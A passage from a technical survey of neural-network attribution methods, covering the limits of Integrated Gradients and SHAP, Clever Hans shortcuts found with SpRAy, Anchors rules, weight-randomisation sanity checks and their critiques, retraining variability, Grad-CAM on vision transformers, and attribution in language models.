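The gradient at x = 1 is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it distinguishes the two functions that Integrated Gradients could not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, which follows from the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients can fail even for arbitrarily small changes because its result depends on how the network behaves at the baseline, far from the input.

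How small is small enough depends on the network, as the example of max(a, b) showed.

The paper also cites a related 2022 result by Fokkema and colleagues, which connects this problem with stability. They studied recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would change the decision. Suppose a network accepts values below −1 and above 1. A person at −0.01 should move down, and a person at 0.01 should move up. A method whose attributions change smoothly must give these two people nearly the same attribution, so it can't give both clear and correct advice. In such cases, making the maps more stable makes them less useful for recourse.

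### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues give a partial answer for simple functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1, the attribution and the gradient have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

With n = 2, averaging the attributions over the baselines −0.8 and 0.8 gives a(1 − 0.64) − 1 = 0.36a − 1, because both baselines square to 0.64. This average is positive only if a is above about 2.78, while the gradient, 2a − 1, is positive if a is above 0.5. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time.

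The published proof works only if the baselines average zero, although the paper states the result without that condition. With a single baseline of 0.8, the attribution becomes 0.36a − 0.2, and its sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. This baseline is close to the input, so the attribution mostly reflects the slope nearby. A black image is far from most photographs, so the first case is more relevant.

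### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples at random.

They changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and ran the network on 20 such versions of the example. This gave them the correct answers to two questions:

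- Recourse: does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it?
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does for 80% of features?

They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone. For recourse, they took a high positive attribution to mean that the feature should be raised. For spurious features, they took a large attribution of either sign to mean that the model is sensitive to the feature. They repeated this with 40 different cut-offs for what counts as high or large.

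SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, but both were often near chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

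The gradient's failure on images is surprising, because changing one pixel by a tenth of its range is a small change. The cause may be partly numerical, since a single pixel affects these networks so little that even smaller changes sometimes left the computed output unchanged. The researchers also tested only ten randomly chosen pixels per image, many of which were probably background.

People rarely ask about single pixels. A radiologist, for example, wants to know whether a marker or a shadow matters, and these experiments don't show how well a map can be used to find out. The theorem still applies when pixels are grouped, because its proof extends to groups of features.

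Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover Grad-CAM, which doesn't satisfy completeness in general. In a network like ResNet-50, the weighted sum behind a Grad-CAM map does correctly predict the effect of setting one cell of every feature map to zero. The score falls by exactly that cell's value in the sum, because the layers after the feature maps only average and add. But editing a photograph can't set a cell to zero. Covering the patch beneath the cell gives it some other value and changes neighbouring cells too, so the prediction doesn't apply to the edited photograph.

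Integrated Gradients measures contribution, but these tests judge it by the effects of small changes, a comparison Yeh and colleagues had already advised against. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help people like the cancer researchers, who used Shapley values to predict what would happen if a rule changed.

### From one photograph to the whole class

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses ships to show why a map for one photograph can't represent the whole class. A map of one ship might highlight the sails, and a map of another the wheelhouse.

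Their best-known example is also about horses. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises edge patterns in eight areas of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6 and 80.5.

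The researchers made maps of both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation. For one photograph, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher classifier labelled it "horse".

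One map suggested the problem only because the researchers happened to look at a photograph with a tag. If a classifier relies on a tag in 20% of photographs, the map of one random photograph has an 80% chance of missing it, and ten such maps have an 11% chance of all missing it. If the classifier uses a shortcut in only 1% of photographs, a viewer needs 299 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the map shows the shortcut whenever the classifier uses it and that the viewer always recognises it.

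This is why *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that individual heatmaps can't show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts.

### Averaging maps

The simplest way to combine maps is to average them. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher classifier's average map for horses was brightest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the tags were. Its average map for boats was bright along the bottom because the classifier relied on water in almost every boat photograph. The neural network's average maps were brightest near the centre for both classes.

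Average attribution across images can't show whether a classifier relies on a feature slightly in every image or heavily in a few. Suppose that in 20 of 100 horse photographs a tag gets 80% of the attribution and the horse 20%, while in the other 80 the horse gets all of it. The tag then averages 16% and the horse 84%, the same as if all 100 photographs had a tag that got 16%. Removing the tags could change 20 predictions in the first case but might change none in the second.

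Averaging also exaggerates features that stay in one place. If the horse appears equally often in five different positions, its 84% spreads over five areas, with about 17% in each. The tag is always in the same corner, so its 16% stays in one area, which looks nearly as bright on the average map as each of the horse's five.

To avoid this second problem, Lapuschkin and colleagues used hand-drawn boxes around the objects. For each image, they divided the average positive attribution per pixel outside the box by the average inside it, then averaged the ratios over each class. A ratio of 0.5 means that a highlighted background pixel gets, on average, half as much attribution as a highlighted object pixel, wherever the object is. The neural network had much lower ratios than the Fisher classifier for most classes. Its ratios were higher for classes such as chairs, sofas and dining tables, which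 often appear together in photographs. The ratio shows that a classifier uses the background but not which part of it, and it requires boxes for every image.

### Clustering maps

Clustering keeps the differences between maps that averaging removes. Lapuschkin and colleagues call their method Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It has four steps:

1. Make a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each map to a small grid, such as 20 × 20, by adding up the attributions within each square.
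3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Look at examples from each group.

The third step uses the eigenvalues of a table with one row and one column for each map. Each map's row has its number of links on the diagonal and −1 in the column of every map it is linked to. If the maps form completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups.

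If four maps form two linked pairs with no link between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. Real maps usually have some links between groups, so the researchers look for a jump rather than for exact zeros.

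For the Fisher classifier's horse maps, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other horse-riding surroundings. Clustering the photographs themselves sorted them by colour and composition, so it didn't reveal these groups. The neural network's horse maps formed one main group.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. The neural network needed square images, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and one group of maps highlighted it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used the padding.

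In the 2026 reproducibility study, half the handwritten zeros in the data were red and the rest white. The maps for zeros formed two distinct groups, one where the model recognised the digit by colour and one where it used shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the maps as points on a plane, so a person can look for clumps.

The groups depend partly on where things appear in the image. SpRAy put tags in portrait and landscape photographs into different groups, although the classifier used them in the same way. A shortcut that appears in a different place each time, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion, may not form a group at all. If the classifier uses the same shortcut for every image, that shortcut won't stand out, and an average map can be more useful, as with the water beneath the boats.

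### Rules that define their own range

A heatmap doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had earlier introduced LIME, propose explanations that do. An anchor is a rule such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the network predicts that it is positive". The rule applies to every input that meets its conditions, and the user can check whether a given input meets them.

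"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" gives the example of a network that classifies the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight, which is correct for this sentence. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will expect "not" to make it more positive, and will be wrong. The anchor contains both "not" and "bad", so the reader can see that it doesn't apply to "not good".

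An anchor's coverage is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions. Its precision is the share of those inputs for which the network makes the same prediction as for the original. Suppose software makes 1,000 variants of the sentence by swapping in similar words. If 50 of them contain both "not" and "bad", and the network classifies 49 of those 50 as positive, the coverage is 5% and the precision is 98%.

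To find an anchor, the software starts with an empty rule, which covers every input, and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the network on random inputs that meet the conditions, and uses most of the runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each stage. Among the rules that reach the required precision, usually 95%, it returns the one with the highest coverage. In the experiments, this took between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for text looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate and shorter rules tend to cover more.

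Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME on three tables of data by applying each explanation to new cases. These are the results for neural networks:

| Prediction | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied to every case | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at the same precision as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
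| Bad loan | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

A typical anchor for the reoffending network therefore doesn't apply to almost 99% of people. LIME sometimes covered more cases at the same precision, but only because the researchers used the test data to decide when to apply it, which a real user couldn't do. Several well-chosen anchors can together cover many more cases than a single anchor. For a different model of reoffending, an average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, while a selection of ten covered about half.

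The researchers also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do in new cases and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After one explanation of the income model, students with LIME made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time when they did. Students with an anchor made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were always right. But both groups were right about 98% of the time after one explanation of the reoffending model, and students with LIME were slightly more accurate after two explanations of the income model.

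Anchors become very narrow when a prediction is close to changing. One person in the income data had a 57% predicted chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, age, occupation and race. Anchors can also be narrow when the model is more complex. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that anchors stayed precise on all the models it tested, but that they could reach relatively high coverage on simpler models and not on a more complex one.

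Images are harder because an image anchor is a set of patches from one photograph, and no other photograph contains exactly the same patches. The software tests the anchor by pasting other pictures over the rest of the photograph. For a photograph of a beagle, the anchor consisted of parts of the dog, and the network still predicted "beagle" when the rest of the picture showed the sea or a human body. This shows that those patches are enough for the prediction, but the coverage refers to altered copies of this photograph, not to other photographs of beagles. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that their image anchors can't be compared across photographs.

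*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) turns precision into a general test. It takes all the inputs an explanation applies to and checks how often the model gives them the same prediction. Anyone who wanted to test heatmaps this way would first have to decide when a heatmap for one photograph applies to another.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions by changing the input directly, and they also calculate how many runs this takes. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can try random values for it within some range and see whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. If it never does, the feature probably doesn't matter within that range. False positives are impossible, because the user concludes that the feature matters only after seeing such a change.

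It can miss a change that happens only for unusual values. To calculate the risk, the researchers assume a limit L on how fast the output can change. Let δ be the range tested for each feature, ε the smallest change in output that matters, p the number of features and n the number of runs. Their formula for the probability of detecting a change is:

1 − (1 − (2ε / (Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.4. For one feature, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance of detection per run is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. A 90% chance of detection then takes about 22,000 runs, which the researchers round to 20,000. For 20 features, it takes about 210 million runs.

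These figures are too low for the worst case because the formula assumes the largest change isn't near the edge of the tested range. If the change is in a corner, the region where a run would detect it can be half as wide for every feature. The fraction then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and ten features need about 22 million runs.

Most practical questions need far fewer runs because the user already knows which changes are plausible. For example, replacing the hospital marker on an X-ray with each of 20 real ones from other hospitals takes only 20 runs. The result holds only for similar markers on that X-ray.

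The size of a response also doesn't show whether its direction depends on how much of the image is visible. A changed background might lower an object's score in the complete photograph but raise it when part of the photograph is hidden. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) reveals the original and changed images step by step and compares their scores at each step. If the complete images get clearly different scores, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the complete images get almost the same score, all earlier differences count as fragility.

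Lei You tested 72 image classifiers, comparing cases in which the response was almost the same size but the network's behaviour differed. The largest of the three components matched the behaviour in 96.4% of cases, while size alone matched it in 35.0%. But the result depends on how the images are revealed. Changing only that raised the total response by nearly 80%, with most of the increase in fragility.

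The method takes 18 runs per image. In the same comparison, Integrated Gradients took 16 forward and 16 backward passes, occlusion 49 runs, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image, 256. The number of runs grows with the number of inputs tested. Testing 20 markers on each of 1,000 X-rays takes 20,000 runs and shows only the effect of those markers. Making Integrated Gradients maps of the same X-rays with 50 steps takes 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes.

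## What happens to maps when the network changes

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, so a map that looks the same afterwards can't have shown what the network had learned. The opposite problem arises when a hospital retrains its network and accuracy stays the same, but the maps for the same X-rays change. A doctor who sees both maps has no obvious way to choose between them.

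### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of a network's output layer with random numbers and made a new map of the same image. They then randomised the layer below as well, made another map, and continued until no trained weights remained. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In a second version of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. Wang and colleagues mention another option, shuffling a layer's trained weights instead of replacing them with random numbers.

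The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as more of the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several stages of randomization.

Grad-CAM did not do well on structural similarity. After the network changed, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those from guided backpropagation did, possibly because large parts of a Grad-CAM map are smooth or empty both before and after the change.

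The result for Guided Grad-CAM matters because Selvaraju and colleagues used it in their main user studies. Its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues note that such maps might still reflect a network's architecture. The workers who judged VGG-16 more reliable than AlexNet may therefore have been responding partly to differences in architecture rather than to what the networks had learned.

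### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data whose labels they had shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. A large enough network can memorise such labels, and theirs reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

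If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. When Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of test on images of digits, the gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected areas. Guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients, many attributions changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. They warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

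### Why a random network can produce a sensible map

Some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues use a very small network to show how this can happen. It slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results.

A row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 has one edge, between the third and fourth pixels. Suppose the filter multiplies each pixel by −3 and its right-hand neighbour by 2, and adds the products, giving −1, −1, 7, −5 and −5. Only the third result is positive, so only that unit affects the output. The gradient is −3 for the third pixel, 2 for the fourth and 0 for the rest, which marks the edge exactly.

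With weights of 2 and −1 instead, the gradients are 2, 1, −1, 2, 1, −1. The values again jump between the third and fourth pixels, although the ends of the row stand out too. The filter's weights are arbitrary in both cases. The edge appears because the ReLUs switch on and off there, while within an area of constant brightness they are all in the same state.

Another reason Integrated Gradients reproduces the image is that it multiplies the average gradient for each pixel by that pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, this difference is zero for black pixels, so the map is zero there too. Nearly 80% of the pixels in MNIST, a set of white digits on black, are black, so with this baseline any network's map will have the shape of the digit.

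In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They compared maps of 50 MNIST images before and after randomisation. The result depended on how they calculated the rank correlation:

| How they compared the maps | Rank correlation with the random network's map |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
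| Absolute values, only pixels that aren't black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | About 0 |

A correlation of 0.4 is what one would expect from chance. When the researchers multiplied the same digit image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the results had an average correlation of 0.42, because bright pixels tend to get large values in both. Adebayo and colleagues' later paper reports that the correlation of signed values drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized.

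Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the weights, but the usual way of displaying it can hide this. Suppose two pixels have attributions of 0.5 and −0.3 in the trained network, and −0.4 and 0.6 in the random one. If software shows absolute values, both pixels are bright in both maps. Separate colours for positive and negative attributions would show that each has changed sign. Rescaling also hides the fall in the total of the attributions towards zero on these digits as the network's weights were randomised.

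### Objections to the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the choice of images can decide the outcome of these checks. In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network might reasonably do so too. If the two maps look alike, the similarity is no evidence for or against the attribution method. Many ImageNet photographs are similar to MNIST images in that they contain one object in the centre.

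They treat this as confounding, because the task affects both what the network learns and which images the researchers examine. Their remedy is to average over several tasks:

effect for image x = Σₜ (map of x from the network trained on task t − map of x from the random network) × P(t | x)

Here P(t | x) is the probability that x came from task t. One additional task was to tell complete digits from digits missing their bottom half. Complete digits can occur in both this task and ordinary MNIST. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for the trained and random networks on the ordinary task, but clearly different maps on the new one.

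Yona and Greenfeld also tested pictures that contained two objects. In one dataset, each picture paired a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from another, such as an espresso with a baboon, and the correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures reached about 77% accuracy. In the example they show, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a network with random weights. The plain gradient gave the same result.

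Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. The evidence consists of example maps without summary statistics, so it doesn't show how reliably this happens. For an ordinary photograph of one object, the map may still look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise is rewarded by the usual measures of similarity. Structural similarity includes this factor, calculated for small patches of the two maps A and B:

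(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

If both variances are 0.04 and the small constant C is 0.0009, the factor is 1 for identical maps and about 0.01 for unrelated ones. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers for every map would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so methods based on them have an advantage.

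*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) shows how easily people read too much into a good result. It introduces HiT, a vision transformer designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes. HiT's maps changed a lot when the researchers randomised its weights, which shows that the maps depend on the weights. The paper also takes the change as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but maps of random noise would have changed as much.

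Binder and colleagues' other objection is that a network with random upper layers still has trained lower layers. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so an accurate map will leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When they randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, the maps still showed the outlines of a fish and the fingers holding it, and still marked the lake and grass as unimportant.

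Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two units with activations of 5 and 1 feed into the same neuron through random weights. When the stronger unit raises the neuron's input, the weaker one raises it by more only about 6% of the time. Randomising the weights changes the output a great deal, but the same parts of the image usually dominate it.

In a ResNet, skip connections carry each block's input past the block and add it to the result. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the originals. The maps hardly changed, which was correct because the network hadn't changed much either.

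These problems can reverse the ranking of methods. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin, although they had done worse on randomisation. Five of the paper's six authors helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the result, but their argument about noise follows from the formula.

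### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the test, one of which is to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and to randomise the network from the bottom up so that no trained lower layers remain beneath random ones. This increased the similarity between maps made before and after randomisation for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but barely changed it for guided backpropagation. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explained part of the gap, but most of it remained.

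The other change is to stop comparing the maps pixel by pixel. Hedström and colleagues sort the attributions into bins by size and calculate the entropy, which is low if most values fall in a few bins and high if they spread evenly. They expect a completely random network to give a more disordered map. The result is:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If 90% of a trained network's attributions fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.325. An even split gives 0.693, a relative increase of (0.693 − 0.325) / 0.325, or about 1.13. An edge detector scores 0 because its output doesn't depend on the network.

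But entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. If a bright patch moved from a dog to the sky with its values unchanged, the result would also be 0.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on its weights. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a simple check of whether randomisation changes the map at all, but would not use it to rank the methods that pass. The check is most informative when the whole network is random and the image contains several objects, only one of which the trained network should use. If the map doesn't change even then, the method is hard to defend.

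### Training the same network again

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Their maps may differ even if their accuracy is the same and a developer regards them as interchangeable.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The researchers divided the data into five folds and trained a network for each. Usually, each network in this procedure trains on four of the five folds, so any two would share three quarters of their training images. For each architecture, they compared the maps that seven attribution methods produced for every pair of networks.

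For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25, and the highest were around 0.5. For most pairs of VGG19 or InceptionV3 networks, one network's map would therefore help very little in predicting the other's. ResNet50 and Xception had higher medians, some above 0.5. The correlations don't show how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from real differences in what the networks use.

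The glaucoma study also describes a similar experiment from 2020, in which Arun and colleagues trained two copies of InceptionV3, starting from different random weights, to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The agreement between the two copies' maps varied considerably between attribution methods. They call this agreement repeatability and counted higher agreement as better.

A method can score well on repeatability because its maps barely depend on the network, which is the fault the randomisation test is meant to detect. An edge detector gives the same map for every network, so its repeatability is perfect. Guided backpropagation could also score well for this reason. High agreement between retrained networks is encouraging only if the same method gives a clearly different map for a network with random weights.

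### When two different maps are both right

Suppose a disease always causes a shadow in both lungs. One network has learned to look only at the left lung and another only at the right. Let x₁ be 1 if the left lung has a shadow and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be the same for the right lung:

f = x₁

g = x₂

Both networks diagnose every patient correctly. For a sick patient and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. Each map describes its own network exactly. A doctor who read the first map as a description of the disease would conclude that the disease affects only the left lung.

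In this example, the difference between the maps is useful because it shows that the two networks will give different predictions for a patient with a shadow in only one lung. Their accuracy on the existing patients could not show this. If x₂ were a hospital's marker instead of a shadow, the maps would also suggest which network will fail at another hospital.

Yona and Greenfeld built a test case in which they knew what each map should highlight. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. On the same image, the first network's maps correctly highlighted the digit, and the second's correctly highlighted the added shape. This shows that two accurate networks can have different maps that are both correct. But these networks had different tasks, so the case doesn't show how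 often this explains differences between the maps of networks trained for the same task.

If two networks' Integrated Gradients maps differ for the same image and baseline, their outputs must differ for some inputs, because the method satisfies implementation invariance. Those inputs may, however, be dim images on the path from a black baseline, which no scanner would produce. Grad-CAM maps can differ even between networks whose outputs are the same for every input.

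A researcher can test whether a difference between two networks' maps matters by editing the image and running both networks on it. If only the first network's map highlights the left lung, replacing the shadow there with healthy tissue should lower only the first network's score. If both scores fall by the same amount, the networks differ less than their maps suggest.

When retrained networks produce different maps, one option is to average them. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which covers both lungs. This map is correct for a hospital that averages the two networks' scores. If the hospital uses only f, the averaged map attributes half of the prediction to the right lung, which f did not use.

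Someone can also alter a network so that its maps become misleading while its predictions stay the same.

### Applying Grad-CAM to vision transformers

Grad-CAM needs a layer whose values form a grid that matches the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. ViT-B/16, for example, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into 768 numbers. Software can arrange these lists in the patches' original positions to form 768 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, and the rest of Grad-CAM works as before.

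Many vision transformers make their prediction from an extra list of numbers, the class token, which collects information from the image patches through a process called attention. After the last attention step, the patches no longer affect the prediction, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map computed there is blank. Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point in these networks.

Attention also lets any patch collect information from any other, from the first layer on. If the network copies information about a tumour in the centre of a scan into a patch at the edge, and later layers read it from there, Grad-CAM will highlight the edge. A cell in a convolutional network can also depend on distant pixels, but in a transformer nothing ties a patch's later values to its own part of the image. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because it attributes the score to the pixels themselves,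 and it works on transformers without adaptation.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) compared 11 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and the image part of CLIP. The researchers ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks, so the best possible result is 1 and the worst is 11. These are some of the results for ImageNet from the study's supplement:

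| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.67 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.83 | 8.67 | 8.17 |
| Plain gradient | 9.50 | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Occlusion | 5.33 | 7.17 | 6.83 |

Guided backpropagation has the best average of all 11 methods on ResNet-50, even though it did worst in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. On the two transformers it drops to the level of the plain gradient, with insertion and deletion results identical to three decimal places. The likely reason is that guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, and these transformers use a smoother activation function instead, so the software has nothing to change and returns the plain gradient.

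Grad-CAM transfers better, but its exact rank is uncertain. The main paper gives it an average rank of 2.67 on ResNet-50, while the figures in the supplement give 4.50. Of the six measures, one is meant to record the network's confidence and another whether its answer is correct, but the supplement lists the same values for both on ImageNet, so the average counts one of Grad-CAM's best results twice. Counting it once would put Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 at 5.2.

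The order changes again on medical images, where Grad-CAM came first overall on ViT-Base, fourth on ResNet-50 and second on CLIP, behind occlusion. The researchers conclude that the best method depends on the architecture, the training and the type of image. Some of these rankings reflect very small differences. For ResNet-50 on images of blood cells, all 11 methods scored between 0.497 and 0.501 on the two measures that gave identical values. On two other datasets, ResNet-50 put nearly every image in the same class, so there was little for any map to explain.

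The researchers attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP partly to training, because they say both use patches of 32 × 32 pixels. But according to the supplement, the ViT-Base network for ImageNet used patches of 16 × 16, so patch size may explain some of the difference.

### Attribution in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. It represents each token in the text as a list of numbers. Integrated Gradients gives each of these numbers an attribution, and the sum of the attributions in a token's list is the attribution for that token.

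Here are invented attributions for the text "The capital of France is". The score for "Paris" rises from 1 at the baseline to 8, and the score for "Rome" from 1 to 5:

| Token | For "Paris" | For "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| capital | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| of | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| France | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| is | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

In the attributions for "Paris", "capital" looks important, but it raises the score for "Rome" by just as much. The last column shows that "France" accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. By linearity, attributing the difference directly would give the same values. This partly answers Rudin's complaint about the husky and the flute, because it shows why the model scored one answer above another.

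A longer answer needs more maps because the model predicts each token separately. With 50 steps per map, an answer of 200 tokens takes 10,000 backward passes. Each new token also depends on earlier tokens in the answer, so part of the attribution goes to the model's own words instead of the user's. A single map can explain the probability of the whole answer, but it won't show which part of the question led to which part of the answer.

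Grad-CAM is less useful here. The row of tokens could replace the grid, but attention moves information between tokens just as it does between patches. By a late layer, the numbers for "is" may contain the information about France that the model uses, so a Grad-CAM map could highlight "is".

Randomisation tests are also harder to interpret in language models, because most have skip connections around every block. Randomising a single block may therefore leave much of the model's behaviour intact, as in Binder and colleagues' ResNet, and if it does, an accurate map should hardly change.

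Many companies offer their language models only as an online service, so users can't calculate gradients. They can still replace a word in the prompt, such as "France" with "Italy", and see whether the answer changes.

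## How maps fare against known answers, radiologists and users

Different attribution methods often rank features differently for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they came across such disagreements in their daily work.

Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient, on tables, text and images. They used top-k overlap, rank correlation and some stricter measures. Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's features as age (+), income (−), debts (+), and another ranks them as income (−), age (+), debts (−). The top-3 overlap is 1. Only debts has the same rank in both lists, so agreement on rank is 1/3. Age and income have the same sign in both, so agreement on sign is 2/3. No feature matches in both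 rank and sign, so agreement on both is 0.

The six methods often disagreed, and the disagreement tended to grow as the models became more complex. In an online study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule of thumb or didn't know how to choose. Some preferred the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, while others chose the explanation that matched their intuition.

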